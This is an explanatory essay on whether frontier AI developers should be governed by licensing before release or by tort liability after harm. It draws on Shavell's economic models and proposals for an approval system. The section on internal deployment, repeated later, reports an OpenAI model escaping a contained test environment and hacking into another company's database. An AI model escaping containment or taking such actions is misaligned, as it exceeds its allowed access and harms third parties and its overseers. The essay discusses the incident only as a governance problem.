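# Licensing before release or liability after harm: two ways to govern frontier AI

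## What licensing and liability are, and what each could control in AI development

Licensing and liability are two legal methods of controlling dangerous activity. Under licensing, a person or company needs official permission before acting. Under liability, they may act without permission, but a court can make them pay for the harm that results. Many activities fall under both. A driver, for example, needs a licence and must also pay for the damage if she drives carelessly. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how to apply the two methods to frontier AI developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

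Suppose a company has just finished such a model, and its own tests suggest that the model could help someone with no training in biology make a biological weapon. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* recounts a similar real case. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were nearly able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of its models had reached that point.

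Officials could act now, before anyone outside the company has used the model, by demanding the test results, insisting on stronger safeguards, or forbidding the release. Or the state could let the company decide, and leave it to the courts to make the company pay if an attack follows. An *ex ante* control is a legal requirement that applies before harm occurs, such as a mandatory test. In *ex post* adjudication, a court or agency decides after harm or a violation who must pay or stop. The two overlap when, for example, a company is fined for skipping a mandatory test even though its model has hurt nobody. The requirement is ex ante, but its enforcement is ex post.

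### How a licence works

A licence is official permission without which a developer may not train or release a model. The developer applies with the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, a description of the safeguards, and a plan for preventing theft of the model. The regulator compares this evidence with a safety standard, then refuses the licence, grants it, or grants it with conditions, such as limiting the model to certain users or requiring the company to report accidents. The regulator can revoke the licence if the company breaks the conditions. The burden of proof is on the applicant throughout, so the company cannot release a weapon-capable model until the regulator agrees, even if nobody has shown that the model would cause harm.

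*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by twenty-four contributors from AI companies, universities and research institutes, considers licences for both deploying and developing AI models. A company would need a deployment licence to release a model widely, much as a drug company must properly test a new medicine before selling it. A development licence would cover training. Before a training run, the company might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of risks and safety incidents, and has assessed the risks of that run.

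Governments seldom require permission this early, but American law has precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate even to test them. Most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government, undergo security assessments and submit to inspections. A regulator can also license companies instead of individual models, much as bank supervisors license banks. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, and worried that licensing the models of that time could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

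### How a lawsuit works

The ordinary route to compensation is tort law, the mostly judge-made law that lets the victim of an accident or a wrong sue whoever caused it. It needs no new statute to apply to frontier AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that they, like everyone else, already owe a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

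Suppose somebody uses the model to make a pathogen, and a woman who falls ill sues the developer. She has an injury, and the developer owed a duty to people whom its work foreseeably put at risk of physical harm. If she had lost only money, she might have no case. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer has no remedy under existing negligence law, since the duty to avoid causing purely financial loss is narrow.

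She must next prove breach, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts consider expert opinion and industry practice. If other developers test for biological risks and this one did not, a court will probably count that heavily against it. Violating a safety statute can be close to conclusive proof of breach, so rules set in advance affect lawsuits even when the regulator never acts. Compliance is weaker evidence in the company's favor, and unless a legislature has provided otherwise, a company that obeyed every regulation can still lose.

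Causation is likely to be the hardest part to prove. The patient has to show that the attacker would have failed without the model, or would have failed if the developer had added reasonable safeguards. Even if she shows this, American courts now tend not to hold a defendant liable for a third person's crime that it could not have foreseen. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the industry's own public warnings about misuse make it foreseeable, but they also point out that courts have sometimes shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse. Different states may well reach different answers about AI. If the patient wins, she recovers damages for her losses and perhaps additional punitive damages, which are meant to punish or deter. Most claims settle first, and a case that goes to final judgment can take years or even decades.

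The patient's suit rests on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies even when the defendant took reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a case in which researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm, to find out whether it can, and the worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. Under negligence, the company pays only if its containment was not good enough. If it took every reasonable precaution and nobody could have expected it to find the flaw, the owners of the machines bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the company pays either way.

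The choice between strict liability and negligence also changes what a court has to know. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), an economist's survey of the field, explains that under strict liability the court needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine how much care was appropriate and how much the defendant took. For a frontier model, that means deciding how many weeks of testing were enough, and specialists may disagree about that.

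Negligence is the normal rule. Courts keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives or keeping wild animals, and are slow to add others. Frontier AI development could conceivably be added. But courts typically stop applying strict liability to a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control, so strict liability may be more likely to cover a computer worm that escapes from its developer than a released model that a stranger misuses. Products liability mixes strict and negligence-like rules for defective goods, but most states have not settled whether software counts as a "product."

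### The range of ex ante controls

A licence is the heaviest of several controls that a government could impose before harm. From lightest to heaviest they run roughly as follows.

| Control | What the developer must do | What the regulator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government that it is building a model of a certain kind | Knowledge of whom to watch |
| Disclosure | Publish or file its safety plans, test results and serious incidents | A record to hold the company to |
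| Mandatory testing | Check for dangerous capabilities before release | Evidence about each model, and a penalty for skipping the checks |
| Outside audit | Open its models and practices to independent evaluators | Findings that the company did not write |
| Approval to release | Wait for permission before making the model available | Power to refuse or attach conditions |
| Licence to train | Wait for permission before starting the training run | The same power, before the model exists |

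The biggest step in the table is from audit to approval. A developer under a testing rule can get alarming results and release the model anyway, unless another law stops it. Pre-deployment testing amounts to a licence only if release depends on the result. The heavier controls also need the lighter ones, because a regulator who cannot see test results has no basis for granting or refusing approval.

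American law on frontier models sits near the top of the table. California and New York require safety frameworks and incident reports, and Ramakrishnan calls the overall oversight "anemic and haphazard". Federal proposals go further, to very different degrees. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill drafted by Anthropic that includes mandatory tests and registered outside evaluators. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal goes furthest, requiring AI companies to hold a public charter, renewable every ten years, and to get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), both parties show some interest in rules for frontier models, but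 the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because different parties control Congress and the White House.

### Courts can act before harm too

Courts can award compensation after harm, but they can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before anyone has been harmed. Early in a case, an American judge will usually grant one only if the applicant is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair.

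Several parties want courts to be able to halt AI development or block risky models. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Another lawsuit could halt work on new models at three companies, according to *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building new* (Tom's Guide). *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told California's governor the state should be able to ask a court to block seriously risky models. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, too, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

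A licence and an injunction differ mainly in what happens by default. Under licensing, a developer cannot release a model until it is approved, whereas a state that relies on injunctions has to notice the danger, gather evidence and persuade a judge to stop the release, possibly within days. A direct government power to block releases, like the one in the Senate draft covered by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would remove the need to persuade a judge, but developers might still be allowed to release models unless the government acted.

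### Four stages at which the state can step in

A model can do damage before release as well as after, starting in training. The developer first feeds the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next fragment of text well. Further training, such as rewarding the model for correct solutions to hard problems, has produced most of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. While the model is only a file on the company's computers, there is little harm to sue over unless it escapes or is stolen. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, and a victim could then sue the developer for guarding the weights carelessly. A licence to train could require good security from the start.

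**Internal deployment** is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. Companies do this chiefly to speed up their own AI research. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked into another company's database, an incident that Ramakrishnan treats as the first known case of its kind. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented it, because the model was not being released. Products liability would probably not cover it either, because there was no sale, but negligence law could. A development licence with conditions on internal use could also cover it. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that internal use and small trials blur the line between developing a model and deploying it.

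The form of a model's **release** affects what a regulator can do afterwards. In a closed release, people reach the model through a website or a programming interface while the company keeps the weights, so it can watch for suspicious requests, repair faults and cut users off. In an open release, anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and pass copies on. Some companies choose a middle course. Anthropic, for example, gave one powerful recent model to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Revoking a licence would take a closed model off the market but leave every downloaded copy of an open one in circulation, so almost all of a regulator's control over an open model lies in the initial decision to license it.

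During **use**, other companies adapt the model and the public uses it in ways the developer never considered. Regulators can still require monitoring and incident reports, but courts are most useful at this stage because they can examine an actual injury and actual conduct. They then have to divide responsibility. If a university carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis, Ramakrishnan would expect the university to be liable and not the developer, unless the developer had reason to suspect carelessness. He makes a similar point about a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, and he thinks virtually any court would reject that result.

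### The question, and the facts behind it

Should developers of the most capable AI systems need permission, testing or approval before they act, or should they answer in court for the harm they cause? One can support both. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they had to pick, but they value lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. Economists have modeled the choice formally, but most answers depend on three matters of fact.

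Licensing and liability both depend on someone being able to detect the danger. A regulator can decide sensibly about a model that could help build weapons only if tests reveal what it can do, and people sometimes discover the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release. Lawsuits require someone to trace the harm to a model after it happens, but a person whose bank password was stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved, or whose model it was.

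The effect of liability also depends on whether the developer can pay. A company worth $100 billion has no more to lose in court from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $100 billion one, so damages beyond that amount give it no further financial reason to be careful.

How well liability works also depends on whether the harm can be undone. A court can order a developer to repay money stolen from a bank account. If people die in an outbreak, it can award money to their families but cannot reverse the deaths. If the attacker used an open model, copies of that model will also remain available.

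## The economic theory of when prior rules beat liability

Economists usually compare legal rules by adding what people spend on preventing accidents to the harm from the accidents that still happen, and they prefer the rule with the lower total. By this test, neither licensing nor liability is better in general. The standard account of when each is better is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), which names four factors: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

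A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives familiar examples of harms suited to liability and harms suited to regulation. Liability works well when somebody chops down a tree in his own yard. He knows far more than any official about the chance that it will hit his neighbor's garage, he can probably pay for the garage, and it will be clear who knocked it down. Liability works much less well when a dam collapses or a hotel burns, because the damage can exceed everything the owner has. It also works badly when a worker develops lung cancer, since doctors may be unable to tell whether his workplace, medical X-rays or neither caused it. Officials may also understand that kind of health risk better than the employer does. Liability costs less to run, because courts have work to do only after somebody has suffered harm, whereas officials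 have to check compliance even if nothing goes wrong.

### Shavell's model

Shavell built the first three considerations into a model. A party spends x dollars on care, such as tests or safety equipment. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident, though each further dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does h dollars of harm. Society wants to minimize the cost of care plus the expected harm:

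x + p(x)h

At the best x, one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. A party that faces only liability minimizes something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

A liable party cannot lose more than it owns, so if an accident causes harm h, it can lose only the smaller of h and its assets y, written min(h, y). It loses this only if someone sues, which happens with probability q. It therefore takes the care that would be right if the harm were only q · min(h, y). If victims always sue and the party can always pay, that equals the full harm, and liability alone leads the party to take the right amount of care. Otherwise it takes too little.

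The regulator can make every party spend a given amount on care, whatever its assets and whether or not anyone would sue it. But it knows only how common each level of harm is in the whole group, not how much harm each party could do, so it sets one standard for all. The best single standard is the level of care that would suit a party that could do the average amount of harm. Parties that could do less harm than average spend too much, and parties that could do more spend too little.

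In Shavell's numerical example, parties could do anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, with every thousand-dollar amount equally common. The probability of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), where x is the dollars spent on care, so each additional $10 of care cuts the risk by about 63 percent. For a party that could do harm h, setting the marginal benefit of care equal to its cost gives 0.1h · e^(−0.1x) = 1, so the best level of care is x = 10 ln(0.1h). At the average harm of $55,000, this comes to about $86.12, which Shavell reports as the best standard when regulation is the only rule. The formula also reproduces the other standards in his example.

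He then tries three combinations of assets and chance of suit. The totals in the table, calculated from the formula, are the average cost per party of care plus expected harm. If every party took the right amount of care, the average would be $94.62.

| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | $86.12 standard alone | Both together | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.13 | $94.73 | $70 |
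| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.13 | $96.04 | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.13 | $96.13 | $86.12 |

With $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of suit, liability is almost as good as perfect care. The uniform standard does worse, partly because it requires the least dangerous parties to spend $86.12 when about $69 would be enough. With $60,000 and a 50 percent chance, the standard does much better than liability. The two are nearly tied for the middle combination. Shavell ranks liability ahead, but by his own formula the standard is about five cents cheaper.

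### Why using both usually wins

Shavell's main result is that combining a standard with liability usually works better than using either one alone. If the standard is the only rule, lowering it makes everybody less careful. If liability also applies, parties that could do a lot of harm already spend more than the minimum, so lowering the standard affects only those that could do little harm. The regulator can therefore lower it to reduce these parties' overspending. In the example with $80,000 and 90 percent, the best standard falls to $70 and affects only parties that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. With $70,000 and 65 percent, the best standard is $76 and the cutoff is about $31,000.

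Regulation alone is enough when liability is very weak. With $60,000 and 50 percent, no party would spend more than about $80 for fear of a lawsuit. That is below the $86.12 standard, so liability adds nothing.

Shavell proves that combining a standard with liability is better whenever liability is imperfect but still strong enough to push some parties above the standard. The gain is very small in his example, and he does not prove that it is large in general. In the $80,000 case, adding a standard to liability saves about a tenth of a cent per party. In the $70,000 case, adding liability to the standard saves about eight cents. In the $60,000 case, relying on liability alone wastes more than three dollars. These numbers are artificial, but they suggest that choosing the wrong single rule can cost far more than failing to add a second.

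### A trillion-dollar version

The same formula shows how far liability could fall short for a frontier AI developer. With the best level of care, the probability of an accident is 10/h. A party that faces only liability stops when the probability is 10/(q · min(h, y)). Dividing the second expression by the first, liability leaves an accident

h / (q · min(h, y))

times as likely as it should be.

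Suppose an AI model could contribute to a $10 trillion disaster, its developer is worth $1 trillion, and victims would have an even chance of tracing the disaster to the developer and winning in court. These numbers are only illustrative. The developer can lose at most $1 trillion, and has only an even chance of losing it, so it treats a $10 trillion disaster like a $500 billion one. The disaster is then 20 times as likely as it would be with the best level of care.

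Suppose that each additional $1 billion spent on care cuts the risk by 63 percent, so that p(x) = e^(−x) with x in billions. The best level of spending is ln(10,000), or about $9.2 billion, which brings the risk down to 1 in 10,000. The developer that faces only liability spends ln(500), or about $6.2 billion, which leaves a risk of 1 in 500. It saves $3 billion, but the expected harm is $20 billion instead of $1 billion.

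The multiple of 20 depends on how fast care reduces risk, and Shavell's curve is only an example. If p(x) were 1/(1 + x) instead, so that the returns to care diminished sooner, the multiple would be the square root of 20, or about 4.5. Shavell also counts only expected dollars, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 trillion is as bad as losing $1 billion for certain. Anyone who thinks the small chance of catastrophe is worse than the certain loss would want even more care.

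Courts could correct for the even chance of suit by doubling the damages, if the developer could pay them. Doubling does not help when the developer lacks the money, because a company that cannot pay $10 trillion cannot pay $20 trillion either. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a chance of escaping suit cuts the expected bill by a fixed proportion, whereas limited assets cap it. The two have the same effect on care in Shavell's model, where care only makes accidents less likely, but they differ when care can also make an accident smaller. Suppose the developer could build a monitoring system that would catch the attack early and halve the damage, from $10 trillion to $5 trillion. If the developer could pay in full but had an even chance of escaping suit, the system would cut its expected bill from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion. If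 it had only $1 trillion, it would gain nothing from the system, because it would lose everything either way.

### What the regulator has to know

A uniform standard does badly in Shavell's model because the regulator cannot tell the parties apart. This matters less for frontier AI because there are only a few developers, so officials could examine each company, or even each AI model, and set a standard to fit. In Shavell's model, a regulator that could do this would get the right level of care from everyone, and liability would add nothing.

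But Shavell also assumes that the regulator knows p(x), meaning exactly how much each additional dollar of care reduces the risk. An AI regulator probably lacks that knowledge. The assumption is reasonable for pasteurizing milk, but nobody can say with any precision how much another month of testing reduces the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon.

When the possible harm is as large as in the trillion-dollar example, a regulator that misjudges p(x) can do worse than liability if its standard is much too lax, but can still do better if its standard is much too strict. Suppose the regulator believes that $1 billion buys as much safety as $2 billion really does. It will require about $5.0 billion of care instead of $9.2 billion, and the disaster will be about 71 times as likely as it should be, compared with 20 times under liability. If the regulator instead thinks care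 is only half as effective as it is, it will require $17 billion. That is nearly $8 billion too much, but the total cost is still well below the $26.2 billion of care and expected harm under liability alone.

But the developer can make the same mistake. If it faces only liability and also thinks care is twice as effective as it is, it will spend only about $3.5 billion on care and leave the disaster 316 times as likely as it should be. So the regulator's ignorance favors liability only if the developer knows more. If it does, liability is also a useful backstop, because the developer will spend $6.2 billion even when the regulator mistakenly requires $5.0 billion.

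Sometimes the regulator knows something that the companies do not. An intelligence agency, for example, might know that a terrorist group is trying to make a particular pathogen. Shavell extends his example to cover this kind of case. Part of the harm is now $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and only the regulator knows which, so the parties assume the average, $10,000. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of suit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 if the true figure is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If the true figure is $0, there should be no standard, because the parties already overestimate the risk. This assumes that the regulator cannot tell them what it knows, perhaps because the information is too technical. Secrecy could also prevent it from sharing the information. If officials could brief the developers fully, they would have less need of a standard.

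A regulator has to be able to observe care as well as know what it achieves. Donald Wittman's *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977) describes the choice between regulation and liability as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. A police officer who checks a driver's speed is monitoring an input, and a court that awards damages for a collision is monitoring an output. Speed is easy to measure and closely related to danger. An AI regulator can count a developer's tests and read its security plans, but a company can run many tests without learning much from them.

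Running costs matter much less for frontier AI than for ordinary accidents. In his example, Shavell estimated about three accidents per 10,000 parties, each costing about $200 to settle or try. That comes to six cents per party, although his paper gives 18 cents. A regulator would be cheaper to run only if it could check each party's compliance for less than that. In the trillion-dollar example, replacing liability with the right standard lowers the total cost of care and expected harm by $16 billion, so even a very expensive agency would be worth paying for.

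### Negligence, insurance and whether to build at all

The calculations so far assume strict liability. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a negligence rule gives a poor company a stronger reason to be careful, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Under strict liability, proper care only makes a lawsuit less likely.

With the exponential p(x), a developer under a negligence rule takes full care as long as h / (q · min(h, y)) is no more than about 2.7. If victims always sued successfully, a developer facing a $10 trillion disaster would take full care only if it had at least about $3.7 trillion in assets. The developer with $1 trillion and an even chance of escaping suit would still be negligent, because full care costs it $9.2 billion and negligence costs it only $7.2 billion ($6.2 billion on care plus $1 billion in expected damages).

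De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci show that a legal minimum can sometimes make proper care cheaper than negligence even if the minimum is below the ideal. If the developer had $5 trillion and the same even chance of being sued, negligence would cost it about $8.8 billion, still slightly less than proper care. But if the law required everyone to spend at least $8.9 billion, negligence would save the developer little, and it would do better to spend another $0.3 billion and escape liability. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci use this to explain why courts treat breaking a safety regulation as negligence but do not treat obeying it as a complete defense. The regulation rules out very careless conduct, and liability encourages the remaining care. The weaker the threat of liability, the closer the minimum must be to the ideal. With assets of only $1 trillion, it would have to be within about $50 million.

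This advantage of negligence may be smaller in practice, because a careless company still escapes liability if its carelessness did not cause the accident. With this included, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that negligence works no better than strict liability when defendants escape suit. When defendants lack assets, negligence can work better, the same or worse, depending on what their care achieves and whether paying for it reduces the money that victims can claim.

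Governments can also require companies to buy insurance. Shavell finds that this works if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and charge accordingly. If they cannot, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care, and compulsory insurance makes things worse. He imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may spend less on training, which it might not have done with its own $200 million at stake. An insurer of frontier AI would have much the same difficulty as a regulator in judging whether a developer's precautions reduce the risk.

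Limited assets also affect whether a company goes ahead with a dangerous project. The developer in the trillion-dollar example expects to spend $7.2 billion on care and damages, so it will go ahead with a project worth $8 billion. But even with the best level of care, the project costs society $10.2 billion in care and expected harm. Requiring that level of care does not fully solve this problem, because a company that follows the rules does not have to pay for the harm that remains. Compulsory insurance can solve it if the premium covers all the expected harm. Licensing training could also solve it if officials may refuse a licence when a project's risks outweigh its benefits, however careful the company is.

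### When nobody knows what a court will require

Shavell's argument for combining the rules depends on injurers who cannot pay or who escape suit. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (working paper 1987, journal article 1990) argues for combining them even when a company could pay for all the harm it caused, because under negligence the company has to guess how much care a court will demand after the accident.

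A little uncertainty about the legal standard can make companies too careful. Suppose a developer expects a court to require ten weeks of safety tests, give or take a few days. Another week of testing costs little compared with paying for an entire disaster, so the developer tests for longer than is worthwhile. Great uncertainty has the opposite effect. If the court might require anything from two weeks to a year, another week hardly changes the developer's chance of losing, and the court may well accept less than the developer has already done, so the developer tests too little. Kolstad and his coauthors gave genetic engineering, then new, as an example of great uncertainty. Frontier AI is an obvious candidate today, since courts have barely begun to decide what reasonable care in building it means.

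A minimum standard can reduce a developer's uncertainty about how much care a court will require. If the law requires at least eight weeks of testing, the developer can no longer hope that a court will accept three, and it may decide to test for longer than eight. So Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a minimum used alongside liability should be lower than the ideal level of care, because otherwise companies would do too much. They also find that the minimum does harm if liability already makes companies too careful.

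Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument needs a mild additional assumption. Schmitz later raised a more serious objection, which De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci report. In the model, the regulator knows the ideal level of care and can enforce it, so it is unclear why liability is needed. The best answer is probably Shavell's, that real regulators do not know the ideal level, but that also gives us less reason to trust the minimum they set. Kolstad and his coauthors accept that uncertainty about the regulatory standard would complicate the case for combining the rules.

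The models above treat harm as an amount of money, so they do not distinguish between an accident that destroys a building and one that kills people. One exception is *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, which deals with victims who can affect their own exposure to the risk and who receive only partial compensation, for example because they die. In that case, negligence liability alone is inefficient, and the best policy may combine it with regulation.

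### Learning before and after release

In Shavell's and Kolstad's models, a company decides once how careful to be. Real companies learn about a product as they test it, and learn more once people use it. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; final version 2022) models both stages. A product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. The company can pay for tests, and at each moment it can abandon the product, continue testing or release it. After release, more evidence arrives, and the company or a regulator can withdraw the product. Without any rules, the company would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because in the model it earns the same whether the product is good or bad.

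Liability makes the company pay for the harm a bad product does for as long as it remains on sale. If the company also received the whole benefit of a good product, full liability would lead it to make the right decisions. Often it receives only part of the benefit. A vaccine, for example, also protects people who never buy it. Full liability then makes the company too cautious, so it abandons some promising products, releases others too late and withdraws them too soon. The paper concludes that damages should then be lower than the harm.

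The most interesting result from Henry and colleagues is about how to combine approval, withdrawal and liability. If a product's benefits to other people are small, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal standards at the ideal level, and liability should discourage companies from spending too much effort on unpromising products. If those benefits are large enough, approval should protect the company from liability completely, and both standards should be more lenient than the ideal, to encourage companies to develop such products. Henry and colleagues think this roughly matches American practice. Most consumer goods need no approval but expose their makers to lawsuits. Aircraft makers face some approval requirements and some liability. Drugs go through long clinical trials, and product liability for them is rare.

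So for frontier AI, much depends on how much of the benefit developers fail to capture. Someone who expects AI to produce cures whose value will go mostly to patients has a reason to protect developers from lawsuits. But this analysis supports that protection only alongside a regulator that approves products and can withdraw them.

Several of the authors' assumptions fit frontier AI badly. In their model, testing costs money but hurts nobody, whereas the OpenAI model that broke into another company's database in July 2026 did so from a test environment. They do not consider companies too poor to pay damages. They also assume that harm mostly builds up over time, so that withdrawing a bad product prevents most of it. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives poor medical advice, but much less so for one that helps with a single devastating attack. The authors acknowledge that when harm comes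 all at once, liability no longer leads the company to withdraw the product, because the damage is already done, and the regulator has to order the withdrawal.

Withdrawal may also be expensive or impossible. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities, such as company mergers, whose effects become known only after they begin and which are expensive to undo. They work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to reopen its decision. Releasing an AI model's weights openly is an extreme case because the release can't be undone, so what officials learn afterward can only help them decide about later models.

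## The case for licensing frontier AI

The case for licensing requires only that lawsuits fail for a small class of disasters, and most supporters of licensing for frontier AI confine their argument to these. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, write in an appendix on definitions that they want to regulate only the development of models that could do harm too serious to remedy adequately afterwards.

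### Why not wait for the harm

Damages cannot undo deaths, but the threat of paying them can prevent deaths if the company has enough money. No company has enough to pay for the largest harms. At $10 million per death, a pandemic that killed ten million people would create $100 trillion in damages, and a worse catastrophe might leave no court able to hear the claim.

Models are also easy to copy. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. The next month, according to Anderljung and colleagues, researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 retraining LLaMA on the output of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. The imitation fell short of the original, but it showed that others can build on a model cheaply once they have its weights.

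A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights will not answer to a court, so supporters of licensing want officials to check a company's security before it trains the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for an American licensing system, cites research by RAND, a policy research organization, suggesting that even heavy spending on security may not keep out the most capable states. If so, no security requirement would be enough to protect a model that such a state badly wants, and regulators could remove the risk only by refusing permission to train it.

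Fines have the same weakness as damages if a regulator can impose them only after a violation. Companies also have a reason to hurry, because the developer that first builds a very valuable model collects most of the reward while everyone bears the risk. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to speed through its tests to meet a launch date. Under a licence, a company can't earn anything from the model until the tests satisfy someone outside the company, so a company in a hurry has a reason to produce convincing evidence, and its competitors have to do the same.

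A licensing regulator also deals with the same few companies repeatedly. *Certified Safe* borrows a point from Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who have studied whether drug approval is a good model for AI. Even a profitable drug company wants to behave well with the regulator, because its future profits depend on approval of its new products. Frontier models go out of date much faster than drugs, so a developer that lost the regulator's trust could soon fall behind.

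Anderljung and colleagues point out that some abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly as models grew (though researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are), and that nobody can test for everything a general-purpose model might do. Supporters of licensing stress this unpredictability as a reason to test models before release, but it also weakens their case, because a regulator could approve a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore propose to keep checking models, for example by repeating a short risk assessment every three months, and to be able to withdraw a model quickly, which is possible only if the developer still controls it.

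### Standards first, licences later

Anderljung and colleagues made licensing the last step of a longer program. Companies, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives would first develop safety standards. The government would also require companies to report what they were building, and would protect employees who disclosed dangers. A supervisory authority would then enforce the standards. It could publicly name violators, fine them and, in the worst cases, bar them from the market. For example, it could bar a company that ignored the authority's instructions and kept releasing models that helped cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage. Licensing would let the authority act before a violation.

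Under the main standard, each model's release would depend on which of four possible results came out of a risk assessment, which outside experts would check.

| What the assessment finds | Example from 2023 | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary school biology questions | Release it with no extra restrictions |
| No severe risk, but considerable doubt | An assistant that reads and summarizes scientific papers as well as a person, without new insights | Release it, watch it closely for perhaps a year and keep the weights from risky parties |
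| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it with safeguards such as identity checks and banned uses |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably control | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | Keep it secure, do not release it and consider deleting it |

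In 2023 these examples were hypothetical. The model that OpenAI described in June 2026, which could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, would belong at least in the third row, so the danger meant to justify licensing has probably arrived. But Anderljung and colleagues also wanted reliable tests and expert regulators to be in place first. They warned that rules written too early could become fixed while the technology changed, and could burden safety research.

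### An approval system, gate by gate

*Certified Safe* describes how a full licensing system could work. It adapts the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) procedure for certifying new aircraft designs to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A company would have to pass four "gates" before releasing a model.

The process starts when a company plans to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any retraining after the main training run. The company reports the planned total, and a company well below the threshold needs no approval. The agency can also review a smaller model if its design is unusual. No known model had reached the threshold when the proposal was written.

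**Permission to train.** A board of independent machine learning experts and senior agency officials then considers an application to train the model. The company has to describe the model, its training data and the people who will use it, and predict how well the model will perform at various points during training. It must also show that it has suitable safety measures and that every data center and office where it will keep the weights is secure. The board sets the precautions according to the company's predictions, so a company that predicts too high has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, while one that predicts too low risks having to stop training partway through.

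During training, inspectors compare the model's performance with the predictions. If a model matched the best existing models after only a third of its training, for example, the board could stop the run. Meanwhile, the agency lists the requirements that the finished model must meet, and the company plans an experiment or argument to show that it meets each one. Aircraft makers work from similar lists, which can be very specific. After takeoff, a twin-engine airliner at 400 feet must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Regulators also add conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Similarly, if an AI model turned out to be able to use the internet by itself, the agency might require it to obey websites' rules for automated visitors.

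The company then runs the experiments. The agency has complete access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and can add secret tests. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a more limited release. Once the board is satisfied, it approves the release in a document listing the permitted uses. Any other use is illegal.

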